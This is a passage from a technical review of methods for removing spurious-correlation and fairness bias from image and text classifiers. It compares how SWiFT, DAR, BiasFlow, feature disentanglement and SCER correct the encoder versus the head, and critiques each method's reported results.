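A feature that shares space with another may remain in the encoder after the network stops using it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a small artificial network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs them. They placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions along the same line and trained the network to stop outputting B.

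With the encoder frozen, the output for B stopped responding, and its AUC for detecting B was 0.505, no better than guessing. Restoring only the constant term in B's output raised the AUC to 0.815, so the information was already present but below the level at which the output responds.

When the encoder could change too, restoring the constant no longer helped, and a linear probe scored 0.511, little better than guessing. A more flexible probe based on decision trees still reached 0.722, compared with 0.931 before the suppression. Adding a little noise to the four numbers lowered that probe's score to 0.502, so only a faint trace of B remained.

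Most of this fading came from training the *other* outputs. When Samanta and colleagues trained only those outputs, the strength of B in the encoder fell from 0.2 to 0.0025, but it stayed at 0.2 when they repeated the training with B absent from the inputs. B was unrelated to the other features, so it only added noise to their outputs, and training reduced that noise by weakening B in the encoder.

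Because A and B point in opposite directions, the encoder's output keeps only the difference between them. An input with A at 0.3 and no B produces the same four numbers as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no head of any kind can distinguish the two inputs.

Samanta and colleagues did not study image classifiers, and they suppressed B deliberately. In a biased classifier, the core feature still helps to predict the label, so training favors keeping it. In the Dominoes networks of Kirichenko and colleagues, the head's output did not reveal the difference between cars and trucks, but linear decoding could still recover it from the encoder until the digit matched the label perfectly. The result with the tree-based probe suggests that the encoder may retain a trace of the trucks even when linear decoding fails, although a trace that faint would be of little use for a repair.

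## Can the encoder be corrected as well as the head?

Several methods change the encoder as well as the head, and some of them reduce bias more than a new head alone does. But the gains vary a lot between datasets, and a gain from changing the encoder does not prove that the encoder was at fault. SWiFT and its predecessor BMFT, the two methods built on the two-source account, test that account most directly because each has one step for the encoder and another for the head.

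### Fairness measures

The papers on these two methods measure bias by comparing two groups of patients, such as those with light and dark skin. The *statistical parity difference* (SPD) is the difference between the groups' shares of positive predictions:

SPD = |P(positive prediction | group 0) − P(positive prediction | group 1)|

*Equalised odds* requires both groups to have the same true-positive rate (the share of actual positives classified as positive) and the same false-positive rate (the share of actual negatives classified as positive). The equalised-odds gap combines the differences between the groups in these two rates into one number, usually by averaging them or taking the larger.

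Suppose 30 of the 100 patients in one group are ill, and 10 of the 100 in another. A perfect classifier flags 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, so its SPD is 0.20, but its equalised-odds gap is 0.

A classifier that calls every lesion benign also scores 0 on both measures, so these measures mean little without a measure of accuracy such as AUC. A gap also doesn't prove that a network uses skin tone as a bias feature. The training data of Xue and colleagues contain about six images of light skin for every image of dark skin, so a network could have a gap only because it has learned less about lesions on dark skin.

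Both papers compare against last-layer fairness fine-tuning, a head-only method from Mao and colleagues. It trains a network normally, then fine-tunes only the last layer with reweighted data and a fairness constraint.

### How SWiFT works

SWiFT (Soft-Mask Weight Fine-Tuning) starts from a trained network and an external dataset labeled with the class and the sensitive attribute. It does not need the original training data. Yan and colleagues keep every image from the smaller attribute group and subsample the larger group to match the smaller one in size and share of positive labels. The attribute then does not predict the label, though one class may still be much larger than the other.

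The method first estimates how much each parameter θᵢ matters for prediction and for bias. It uses the diagonal of the *Fisher information matrix*, which here amounts to an average squared gradient:

prediction importance = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

bias importance = average of (∂B/∂θᵢ)²

L is the cross-entropy loss, weighted to compensate for unequal classes. B is a smooth substitute for the equalised-odds gap. Gradient descent cannot minimise the gap itself, because the gap depends on counts of right and wrong predictions. The substitute is

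B = |m₁(group 0) − m₁(group 1)| + |m₀(group 0) − m₀(group 1)|

where m₁ is the average log-probability of the positive class over a group's positive examples, and m₀ is the same average over its negative examples. A parameter has high importance if a small change to it quickly changes L or B. This does not reveal which feature the parameter helps to encode.

Within each layer, SWiFT rescales both kinds of importance to run from 0 to 1. It then computes a mask value for every parameter:

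Mᵢ = |tanh(bias importance / prediction importance)|

The tanh function keeps M between 0 and 1. M is 0.995 when a parameter's bias importance is three times its prediction importance, 0.76 when the two are equal, and 0.32 when prediction importance is three times bias importance.

The correction itself has two steps:

1. *Encoder.* Freeze the head and fine-tune the encoder on the loss βL + (1 − β)B, with β close to 0 so that reducing the gap takes priority. Multiply each parameter's gradient by its mask value, so that parameters that matter mainly for prediction change least.
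2. *Head.* Freeze the encoder. Set to zero every head weight whose mask value is at least the head's average, then fine-tune the whole head with β close to 1.

The idea of zeroing weights comes from Le and colleagues, whose balanced skin-lesion head had mostly zero weights.

BMFT (Bias-based Weight Masking Fine-Tuning) has the same two steps but a cruder mask. In the ResNet-50 experiments, it updates the half of the parameters with the highest ratio of bias importance to prediction importance and freezes the rest of the encoder. It then resets the whole head to zero.

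This kind of mask should work best when entanglement is mild. If core and bias features depended on the same parameters to the same degree, every ratio would be about 1 and every mask value about 0.76. The mask would then slow all updates equally and do nothing to preserve the core feature.

### Results on skin lesions and chest X-rays

Yan and colleagues trained networks on the ISIC collection to detect melanoma, and on the MIMIC-CXR collection to detect a collapsed lung. They corrected the networks with held-out images from the same collections and tested them on images from other collections. These are the results for ResNet-50, averaged over five folds, where "gap" is the equalised-odds gap:

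| Test set, attribute | AUC, before | AUC, last layer only | AUC, SWiFT | Gap, before | Gap, last layer only | Gap, SWiFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k, skin tone | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.668 | 0.159 | 0.113 | 0.096 |
| DDI, skin tone | 0.601 | 0.590 | 0.625 | 0.113 | 0.088 | 0.064 |
| Atlas, gender | 0.788 | 0.774 | 0.789 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.010 |
| PAD-UFES-20, gender | 0.717 | 0.701 | 0.728 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
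| CheXpert, gender | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| CheXpert, age | 0.871 | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.051 | 0.056 | 0.025 |
| NIH, gender | 0.785 | 0.786 | 0.791 | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| NIH, age | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.792 | 0.078 | 0.081 | 0.062 |

The first four test sets contain skin images and the last four rows are chest X-rays. (The paper's running text gives a gap of 0.064 for Fitzpatrick-17k, but in its table that figure belongs to DDI.)

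SWiFT does at least as well as last-layer fine-tuning in every row, on both measures. The methods differ most in AUC on Fitzpatrick-17k, which SWiFT raises by 0.082 and last-layer fine-tuning lowers by 0.015. SWiFT's AUC there is still only 0.668, which is poor for a diagnostic tool. On the other test sets, SWiFT raises AUC by at most 0.024. The gap on Fitzpatrick-17k is 0.096 with SWiFT and 0.113 with last-layer fine-tuning, a difference smaller than SWiFT's standard deviation across folds (0.026).

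Some results show little or no improvement. On the NIH X-rays, the SPD for gender rose from 0.031 to 0.040. When DenseNet-121 replaced ResNet-50, the gap for age on CheXpert fell only from 0.048 to 0.042, and the gap for gender on NIH stayed at 0.027. With six skin-tone groups instead of two, AUC on Fitzpatrick-17k rose only from 0.586 to 0.599, though the difference in AUC between the best and worst groups fell from 0.048 to 0.030.

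The choice of network made a bigger difference than the correction. EfficientNet-B3 had a gap of 0.047 on Fitzpatrick-17k before any correction, about half the gap that remained in ResNet-50 after SWiFT. SWiFT reduced EfficientNet-B3's gap to 0.019.

Another reason to doubt the X-ray results is that Yan and colleagues fine-tuned those networks with Adam. Adam adjusts for the size of recent gradients, so multiplying all of a parameter's gradients by 0.32 leaves its steps almost unchanged. If they applied the mask as they describe, it can have had little effect on the encoder in these experiments. The improvement probably came from the fairness term, the balanced data and the partial reset of the head. They trained the skin-lesion networks with SGD, where the mask does scale the steps.

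### BMFT's very small gaps

The results for BMFT look more dramatic at first. Xue and colleagues report that it reduced the gap on Fitzpatrick-17k from 0.175 to 0.006. In the 2025 rerun by Yan and colleagues, BMFT left a gap of 0.114 on the same test set. The two papers used different training set-ups, but accuracy suggests a further reason to distrust the first figure:

| Test set, attribute | Share of benign lesions | Accuracy after BMFT | Gap after BMFT |
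|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k, skin tone | 87.0% | 86.5% | 0.006 |
| Atlas, gender | 75.1% | 75.2% | 0.004 |
| DDI, skin tone | 74.0% | 75.9% | 0.075 |
| PAD-UFES-20, skin tone | 96.5% | 90.2% | 0.066 |

The two tiny gaps occur on the two test sets where accuracy almost equals the share of benign lesions. A network that classified nearly every lesion as benign would have that accuracy and a gap close to 0. The figures do not prove that this happened, and it would not explain the rise in AUC on those sets, because AUC does not depend on the threshold between benign and malignant.

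Last-layer fine-tuning on PAD-UFES-20 was an even clearer example. With gender as the attribute, it had a gap of 0.0007 and an accuracy of 96.4%, but its AUC was 0.482, slightly worse than random guessing.

BMFT also widened both gaps on PAD-UFES-20, from 0.041 to 0.066 for skin tone and from 0.017 to 0.037 for gender.

### Do the two steps isolate the two sources?

Yan and colleagues ran each step of SWiFT without the other:

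| Steps applied | Fitzpatrick-17k, AUC | Fitzpatrick-17k, gap | Atlas, AUC | Atlas, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.586 | 0.159 | 0.788 | 0.031 |
| Encoder only | 0.605 | 0.125 | 0.787 | 0.021 |
| Head only | 0.586 | 0.146 | 0.788 | 0.019 |
| Both | 0.668 | 0.096 | 0.789 | 0.010 |

They write that each step alone beats the original network, and that this supports the view that bias comes from both the encoder and the head. But on Fitzpatrick-17k, the head step did not raise AUC, SPD rose from 0.144 to 0.146, and only the equalised-odds gap improved.

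A new head can also do more than the experiment suggests. Last-layer fairness fine-tuning reduced the gap on Fitzpatrick-17k to 0.113, lower than either SWiFT step achieved alone, though it lowered AUC somewhat.

A more basic problem is that changing the encoder can compensate for a fault in the head. In the earlier example of a faulty head, the encoder outputs the bird c and the background s separately, and the head gives them weights of 1 and 3. With the head frozen, fine-tuning can still remove the bias by making the encoder output 0 instead of s. The encoder step would then succeed even though the features were never entangled.

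A new head can remove the background s from the mixed features c + s and c − s, so its success does not show that the encoder kept the core feature c separate from s.

The gains from the two steps are not additive. On Fitzpatrick-17k, the encoder step alone raised AUC by 0.019 and the head step alone did not raise it, yet together they raised it by 0.082. One plausible reason is that the original head suits the original features, so the full benefit of changing the encoder appears only after the head has adapted.

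Other choices matter as much as the division into steps. These variants all include both steps and differ only in the mask or the reset:

| Variant | Fitzpatrick-17k, AUC | Fitzpatrick-17k, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random mask | 0.615 | 0.128 |
| Hard mask | 0.622 | 0.102 |
| No reset of the head | 0.608 | 0.103 |
| Full reset of the head | 0.619 | 0.105 |
| SWiFT as proposed | 0.668 | 0.096 |

The random mask gives a larger gap than the proposed one, so the importance scores appear to be useful. Without the partial reset, most of the gain in AUC disappears but most of the reduction in the gap remains. For age on CheXpert, the partial reset matters much more. SWiFT reduced the gap from 0.051 to 0.044 with no reset, 0.043 with a full reset and 0.025 with a partial one. Most of the improvement there therefore comes from choosing which head weights to reset, even though the encoder was fine-tuned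 in all three cases.

Fitting the same kind of balanced head to the encoder before and after the first step would separate the sources, as Izmailov and colleagues did when they compared ERM with Group DRO. Yan and colleagues do not report this comparison or measure how well a probe can recover the core feature or skin tone. They show heat maps for a few images, in which the corrected network responds more to the lesion.

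### Replacing average pooling

*Deep Attention Reweighting* (DAR), Chew and Wang's method, changes a much smaller part of the encoder. It freezes all the convolutional layers and replaces only the average pooling that follows them, which merges responses to the digit and the object in their stacked images. It then trains the new pooling step together with a new head on balanced data.

Instead of weighting all positions equally, DAR computes

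hⱼ = Σ aⱼ(p) Aⱼ(p), summed over the positions p,

where Aⱼ(p) is the value of unit j at position p, and the weights aⱼ(p) depend on the image. In a simplified version, the network learns a single *query* vector q and compares it with the vector A(p) of all d unit values at each position:

a(p) = exp(q · A(p)/√d) / Σ exp(q · A(p′)/√d), summed over all positions p′.

Suppose an image has two positions, one showing the digit s and the other the object c. If the scaled comparison q · A(p)/√d is 0 for the digit and 3 for the object, their weights are 0.05 and 0.95. The pooled feature is then 0.05s + 0.95c, whereas average pooling would give 0.5s + 0.5c.

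The full method uses several queries and two rounds of attention. The first round adapts the queries to the image, and the second uses the adapted queries to pool the features. DAR adds no information about position, so the weight given to a position depends on what appears there, not on its location.

Chew and Wang used the Core Effect Percentage (CEP) and heat maps to compare DAR with smaller changes to the same network:

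| Retrained part | Output CEP | Share of heat map on the object |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 69.9% | 66.8% |
| Last layer (DFR) | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| Head with an additional layer | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Last convolutional layer and head | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| Attention pooling and head | 95.2% | 95.8% |

A network trained with no link between digit and object had a CEP of 95.6%, so DAR removed nearly all of the digit's additional influence. When the researchers trained the attention and the head to predict the digit instead, the CEP fell to 6.1%. The same frozen convolutional layers can therefore support a decision based almost entirely on either the object or the digit. In this network, most of the correction the encoder needed was in its final pooling step.

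On the benchmarks, the gains in accuracy are smaller. Each network was a ResNet-18 trained from random weights, and DFR and DAR each had 1,000 balanced images for the correction. For the methods that do not use such a set, the researchers added these images to the training data. The table gives average accuracy over the minority groups, which can be higher than worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DFR | DAR |
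|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 65.3% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 82.2% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs in different landscapes, and Spuco-Animals contains birds and dogs on different backgrounds. UrbanCars has two bias features, the background and an object near the car. The versions of Waterbirds and CelebA used here have different group sizes from the standard ones, so these figures can't be compared with those in earlier tables.

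DAR beats DFR on all six datasets, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. Group DRO does better than DAR on Waterbirds, and training on a subsample with balanced groups does slightly better on Spawrious, at 98.8%. On Dominoes, DAR removes almost all of the digit's excess influence but still misclassifies 21% of minority images, so most of the remaining errors are probably failures to recognise the object.

DAR works only when the core and bias features occupy at least partly different places, which is why it gave no clear gain on coloured digits. It also can't supply a core feature that the convolutional layers lack. Spectral decoupling, a training loss designed to improve feature learning, raised the accuracy of both DFR and DAR, so better features and better pooling can complement each other.

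### Features from earlier layers

A network might compute a core feature in an early layer and discard it before the last one. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) tested whether a head with access to every layer could recover such features.

They combined the features from all layers of a ResNet-50 and fitted a linear head to them on balanced data, with a penalty that favours using few features. They then kept the features with the largest weights and fitted a final head to those. For comparison, they also tried a version of DFR that adjusts only the scale and shift parameters of the encoder's normalisation layers. Worst-group accuracies, averaged over five runs, were:

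| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 86.0% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Normalisation parameters only | 85.5% | 89.0% | 53.6% |
| Features from all layers | 88.6% | 90.9% | 69.7% |

On HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, the gain is about the size of the variation between runs. The gain on CelebA is clearer, while performance on Waterbirds gets worse. Most of the selected features came from late layers. If the networks had discarded much core information before the last layer, the gains would probably have been larger and more of the selected features would have come from early layers.

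When Hameed and colleagues selected features on unbalanced data, more of the features came from early layers. They suggest these layers contain strong bias features. So a head with access to the whole encoder still needs suitable data to select the right features.

### Penalising group differences during training

The methods so far repair a network after training. BiasFlow, from Deng and colleagues, adds a penalty while the encoder is learning. For C classes, a bias feature s that is 0 or 1, and d features, the penalty is

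(1/C) Σ ‖μ(y, s = 1) − μ(y, s = 0)‖² / d, summed over the classes y,

where μ is a group's average feature vector. Within each class, it pulls the average for men towards the average for women, for example. This does not remove all information about gender, because two groups can have the same average and still differ in other ways.

The table shows worst-group accuracy without and with the penalty, using ResNet-18 on CelebA and ResNet-50 on the other two datasets:

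| Base method | CelebA | UrbanCars | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% → 54.6% | 56.7% → 82.7% | 79.0% → 83.2% |
| DFR | 80.6% → 81.9% | 78.1% → 83.9% | 91.3% → 91.4% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% → 88.0% | 74.1% → 87.5% | 88.8% → 89.9% |

The DFR row is the most useful for judging the encoder, because DFR gives both encoders a balanced head. On CelebA, the penalty adds 10.7 points with ERM's own head but only 1.3 with DFR. On Waterbirds, the gain almost disappears with DFR. On UrbanCars, however, the penalty still adds 5.8 points with DFR, which suggests that it made the core feature easier for a linear head to recover.

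Deng and colleagues also fitted balanced heads to all their frozen CelebA encoders and found worst-group accuracies of roughly 79% to 84%, a narrower range than the networks' original heads produced. They caution that BiasFlow's gains do not show that the head and the encoder have separate faults.

The penalty makes gender harder to predict from the features. After Group DRO training, a linear probe identified gender with 92.5% accuracy without the penalty and 72.2% with it. The penalty also affected attributes correlated with gender. Probe accuracy for lipstick fell from 88.4% to 67.8%, while accuracy for narrow eyes, which are almost unrelated to gender, changed by only 0.2 points. An encoder corrected for one task may therefore be less useful for another.

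The correction also does not last if biased training continues. After 30 more epochs of ordinary training on CelebA, the Group DRO network had a worst-group accuracy of 42.6% without the penalty and 44.4% with it. The clearest lasting benefit was for DFR, which had a worst-group accuracy of 43.7% without the penalty and 63.5% with it, but the second figure had a standard deviation of 12.7 points.

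### Separate features for disease and confounder

A stricter approach makes the encoder divide its output into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the bias feature, and penalises any dependence between them. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several versions. Their networks minimise

(loss for the disease + loss for the bias feature)/2 + λD(z₁, z₂)

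where D measures dependence. One choice for D is *distance correlation*, which is 0 only if z₁ and z₂ are independent. Another is an estimate of *mutual information*, the amount that one part reveals about the other. The comparison also includes adversarial training, in which the encoder learns features that prevent a second classifier from predicting the bias feature.

The simplest alternative is *rebalancing*, which leaves the loss unchanged and repeats examples from rare groups more often.

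The researchers trained on chest X-rays in which fluid around the lungs matched the patient's sex in 95% of images. They also used retinal scans in which small deposits called drusen matched an artificial image filter equally often. They then reversed the correlation in the test data. To measure what remained entangled, they tried to predict the bias feature from z₁ by looking at each test example's 30 nearest neighbours, where 50% is no better than guessing:

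| Method | X-rays, AUC | Sex predicted from z₁ | Retina, AUC | Filter predicted from z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |

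On the X-rays, rebalancing alone does nearly as well as the best methods, although the rebalanced network's disease features still contain a good deal of information about sex. Removing almost all of that information adds only 0.01 to AUC. On the retinal scans, methods that separate the features more fully have an AUC 0.07 or 0.08 higher than rebalancing alone, though the rebalanced network's AUC varies by 0.09 between folds.

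These encoders give the disease head only two numbers, compared with 2,048 in a ResNet-50. With so few inputs, the head can do little to cancel a bias feature, so separating bias from core features in the encoder may matter more here than in an ordinary classifier.

The study also tests a method based on maximum mean discrepancy. Its AUC was 0.49 on the reversed X-rays, the same as for distance correlation alone, and 0.82 on the reversed retinal scans, where only ERM did worse. The formula in the paper may explain these weak results. It measures the difference between the overall distributions of z₁ and z₂, which is zero even if the two parts are exact copies of each other, so minimising it does not make them independent.

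The benefit of all these methods depends on how strong the correlation is. In a similar experiment on handwritten digits, where line thickness was the bias feature, Müller and Berens found no substantial gain over ERM until the correlation in the training data exceeded 85%.

### Data and cost

The methods differ most in the labels they need:

| Method | Part that changes | Data that need bias labels or balancing |
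|---|---|---|
| DFR | Head | A small held-out set |
| SWiFT | Encoder and head | An external set of about 3,600 to 15,000 images |
| DAR | Pooling and head | A balanced set of 1,000 images |
| Features from all layers | Head, with more inputs | A balanced validation set |
| BiasFlow | Encoder, during training | The whole training set |
| Separate features | Encoder, during training | The whole training set |

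SWiFT may work with less data than the table suggests. On Fitzpatrick-17k, about 700 images were enough to improve both AUC and fairness over the original network, and the results levelled off at about 1,400.

SWiFT also takes much less computation than retraining the network. For skin tone, the original training ran for 200 epochs on 45,489 images, or about 9.1 million image passes. Even if each of SWiFT's two correction steps takes 20 epochs on 3,600 images, the total is 144,000 passes, less than 2% of the original number.

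DAR trains more parameters than DFR but still doesn't train the convolutional layers. In a ResNet-18, each of DAR's two attention layers has about a million weights, compared with 5,130 parameters in a ten-class linear head. BiasFlow and the methods that separate features require training the encoder with the penalty, so they are of little use to a developer who has a finished network but no access to its training data.

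## Does the account hold for language models and large pretrained encoders?

Most of the evidence comes from ResNet-50 and BERT, which date from 2015 and 2018. More recent experiments cover two small language models and several large image encoders. Nearly all of them test classifiers, which assign a label to a text or image. None measures how a bias feature affects the text a language model generates.

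### Planted shortcuts in small language models

Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, two language models with about a billion parameters each, to choose between two labels. Two of the tasks used SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Singh planted a shortcut in a chosen share of the training sentences:

- *Capitals*: negative sentences are in capitals and positive ones in lower case.
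- *Speaker prefix*: positive sentences begin with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:".

The third task used a shortcut that occurs naturally in MultiNLI, where the second sentence is more likely to follow from the first if the two share many words.

Llama's accuracy on clean sentences fell from 93.2% when no training sentence had the capitals shortcut to 49.0% when 99% of the 2,000 training sentences had it. Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. Llama's accuracy was 14 points higher on test sentences with the shortcut than on clean ones when 90% of the training sentences had it, 18 points higher at 95%, and 51 points higher at 99%.

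The usual release of SST-2 is already in lower case. If Singh used it, a classifier that relied only on capitals would label every clean sentence positive and get about half of them right, much as Llama did. Only clean negative training sentences would contradict this shortcut, and at 99% there would be about ten of them. With 10,000 training sentences and the same ratio, there would be about 50, and Llama scored 69.6%. Gemma hardly improved, scoring 61.2%.

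Singh also fitted probes for the label and the shortcut at every layer throughout training, and measured the cosine between the two probes' directions (the CDRE defined earlier). With capitals as the shortcut, the cosine in deep layers rose early and stayed at about 0.27 in Llama and 0.33 in Gemma. These values are the highest in the study, but still correspond to angles of more than 70°. With word overlap as the shortcut, the cosine rose to about 0.15 in Llama and 0.11 in Gemma.

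Singh considers the speaker prefix easy to decode but mostly harmless because its cosine is low. This fits Gemma, which kept 84.2% accuracy on clean sentences at the 99% ratio, but it fits Llama less well. In Llama, the prefix produced a gap of 30 points, twice the gap for word overlap, although the two shortcuts' cosines covered about the same range. So the cosine identifies the most harmful shortcut but does not rank the other two.

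To reduce the reliance, Singh added a penalty to the training loss, with a weight of 0.1. It discourages correlation between the last layer's features along the label direction and along the shortcut direction. Singh refitted the two probes every ten steps on balanced data, so the method needs shortcut labels for that small set only. The comparison method, Just Train Twice (JTT), trains a model, gives the examples it got wrong five times the weight, and trains again. These are the accuracies without the shortcut's help, at a ratio of 99% and with 10,000 training examples:

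| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |

JTT had little to work with on capitals, because the first Llama model made only seven errors on its 10,000 training examples.

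The penalty added exactly 10.0 points in all four cases where it helped, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The main results also come from a single random seed, so the size of the gain needs replication.

The study also can't show whether the encoder or the head was at fault. Singh fine-tuned the whole model and did not fit a new head on the frozen features, so the features may still have separated positive from negative sentences when Llama's accuracy fell to 49.0%.

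### New heads, fine-tuning and erasure

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, compared repairs to the head with repairs to the whole network. They used BERT and RoBERTa, a model of similar design with more extensive pretraining. Their method finds the bias features automatically:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. One pattern checks whether the second sentence contains a negation word.
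2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A language model rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls clearly, the classifier was using the pattern.
4. The remaining patterns define the groups for retraining.

On MultiNLI, this procedure confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The pattern with the strongest statistical link to its label failed the test on both models, so a classifier does not necessarily use a correlation that exists in the data.

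Some of the patterns are not bias features in this report's sense. On CivilComments, they include insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. "Erasure" is LEACE, a method that removes from the features everything a linear probe could use to detect the chosen patterns.

| Method | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa | MultiNLI, BERT | MultiNLI, RoBERTa |
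|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.0% | 55.7% | 62.1% | 71.3% |
| New head on balanced groups | 71.8% | 72.1% | 37.9% | 70.9% |
| Whole network fine-tuned on balanced groups | 67.0% | 71.8% | 68.6% | 74.0% |
| Erasure | 65.4% | 64.6% | 35.2% | 71.3% |

On CivilComments, both models scored highest with a new head. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that RoBERTa scored lower under ERM because it had absorbed demographic shortcuts more deeply. But the two models score almost the same with new heads, so the difference seems to come mainly from how the original heads used the features.

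In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments on MultiNLI, a new head made BERT much worse. They attribute this to the shortcuts being spread over three classes, which they say is too much for a frozen encoder with a new head. This can't be the whole explanation, because a new head improved BERT's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI in the DFR experiments, even when it was fitted on training data. Ravuru and Srivastava balanced many mined patterns at once, rather than negation words alone, and used a different weight penalty. Either change could have produced a poor head. The worst group also has only 87 test examples.

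Removing a pattern from the input changed BERT's predictions about 62% less after retraining than before, whether the researchers had retrained the head or the whole network. The new head therefore relied less on shortcuts, but it also lost information about the core feature.

Erasure probably fails on BERT because the patterns correlate with the labels, which is also why the null-space projection that Kumar and colleagues tested fails. Erasure lowered BERT's ordinary MultiNLI accuracy by about 15 points.

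More pretraining greatly improved accuracy on HANS, a test set in which word overlap is often misleading. In one kind of example, the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. With ordinary training, BERT classified 9.5% of these examples correctly, while RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, classified 80.5% correctly.

### Penalising the bias direction

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposed SCER, a method that acts on features and head weights together. It first computes the mean feature vector of each group. The bias direction Δ_bias is the difference between the means of groups with the same label but different values of the bias feature, averaged over labels. The core direction Δ_core is the difference between the means of groups with different labels but the same value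 of the bias feature.

For a head with weights w, the reliance on a direction Δ is

R(Δ) = (w · Δ)/√(wᵀΣw),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. With several classes, SCER averages this over their weight vectors. Training minimises

worst-group loss + λ₁R(Δ_bias) − λ₂R(Δ_core).

Park and colleagues motivate this with a theorem in which the worst-group error is usually Φ(½R(Δ_bias) − ½R(Δ_core)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

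The earlier classifier has separate features c and s and head weights (1, 3). On balanced data, Δ_core is (2, 0) and Δ_bias is (0, 2), so its reliance is 0.63 on the core direction and 1.90 on the bias direction. Changing the head's weights to (1, 0) makes these values 2 and 0. Changing the encoder to output 0 instead of s does the same. As with SWiFT, a gain therefore doesn't show whether the encoder or the head caused the problem.

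The printed definition also takes the absolute value of each entry of the differences. For the mixed encoder with units c + s and c − s, the core difference is (2, 2) and the bias difference is (2, −2). Their absolute values are both (2, 2), so the two penalties don't distinguish the bird from the background.

Park and colleagues tested SCER on ResNet-50 and BERT only:

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | SCER |
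|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 78.6% | 91.2% |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 76.0% | 76.8% |

The large lead on Waterbirds is partly due to a weak baseline, since Group DRO reached 91.4% in the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues. The gains on coloured digits are more interesting. When colour matched the label in 99% of training images, SCER scored 56.0% and Group DRO 38.7%. When one group was missing from training, the scores were 59.6% and 44.1%.

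In tests by Ravuru and Srivastava, SCER had the best worst-group accuracy for BERT on MultiNLI, at 73.9%. On CivilComments it reached only 67.1%, below the 71.8% from a new head. There they gave SCER a single bias feature, whether any of the mined patterns was present.

### Two bias features in frozen CLIP

Developers often leave CLIP and similar image encoders unchanged and train only a small classifier on their features. Several methods try to remove bias from these features after pretraining. Some use a language model to identify likely bias features, then suppress the matching directions in the feature space that CLIP uses for both images and text.

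Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested these methods on a CLIP encoder with about 300 million parameters. They used UrbanCars, the dataset in which the task is to tell city cars from country cars and both the background and a nearby object are bias features. They classified the corrected features in two ways, with a linear head fitted on the biased training set and with a text rule that picks the class whose description lies closest to the image.

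RoboShot, PRISM and PRISM-mini take their bias features from a language model, while FairerCLIP takes them from the user. SEM does not need them, and it changes only the text side, so it has no separate result with a linear head. The table gives the lowest accuracy over the groups in which both bias features are misleading:

| Method | Linear head | Text rule |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without correction | 38.7% | 0.0% |
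| RoboShot | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| PRISM | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| PRISM, given the true bias features | 17.7% | 30.7% |
| PRISM-mini | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| PRISM-mini, given the true bias features | 21.0% | 9.7% |
| FairerCLIP | 8.1% | 58.1% |
| SEM | – | 61.3% |
| Mertia and colleagues' method | 81.2% | 81.2% |

With a linear head, every earlier method that changes the image features does worse than no correction. FairerCLIP and SEM beat the plain linear classifier, but only under the text rule. The worst group probably has only about 62 test images, judging by the steps between the scores, but the differences are much too large to be explained by the small sample.

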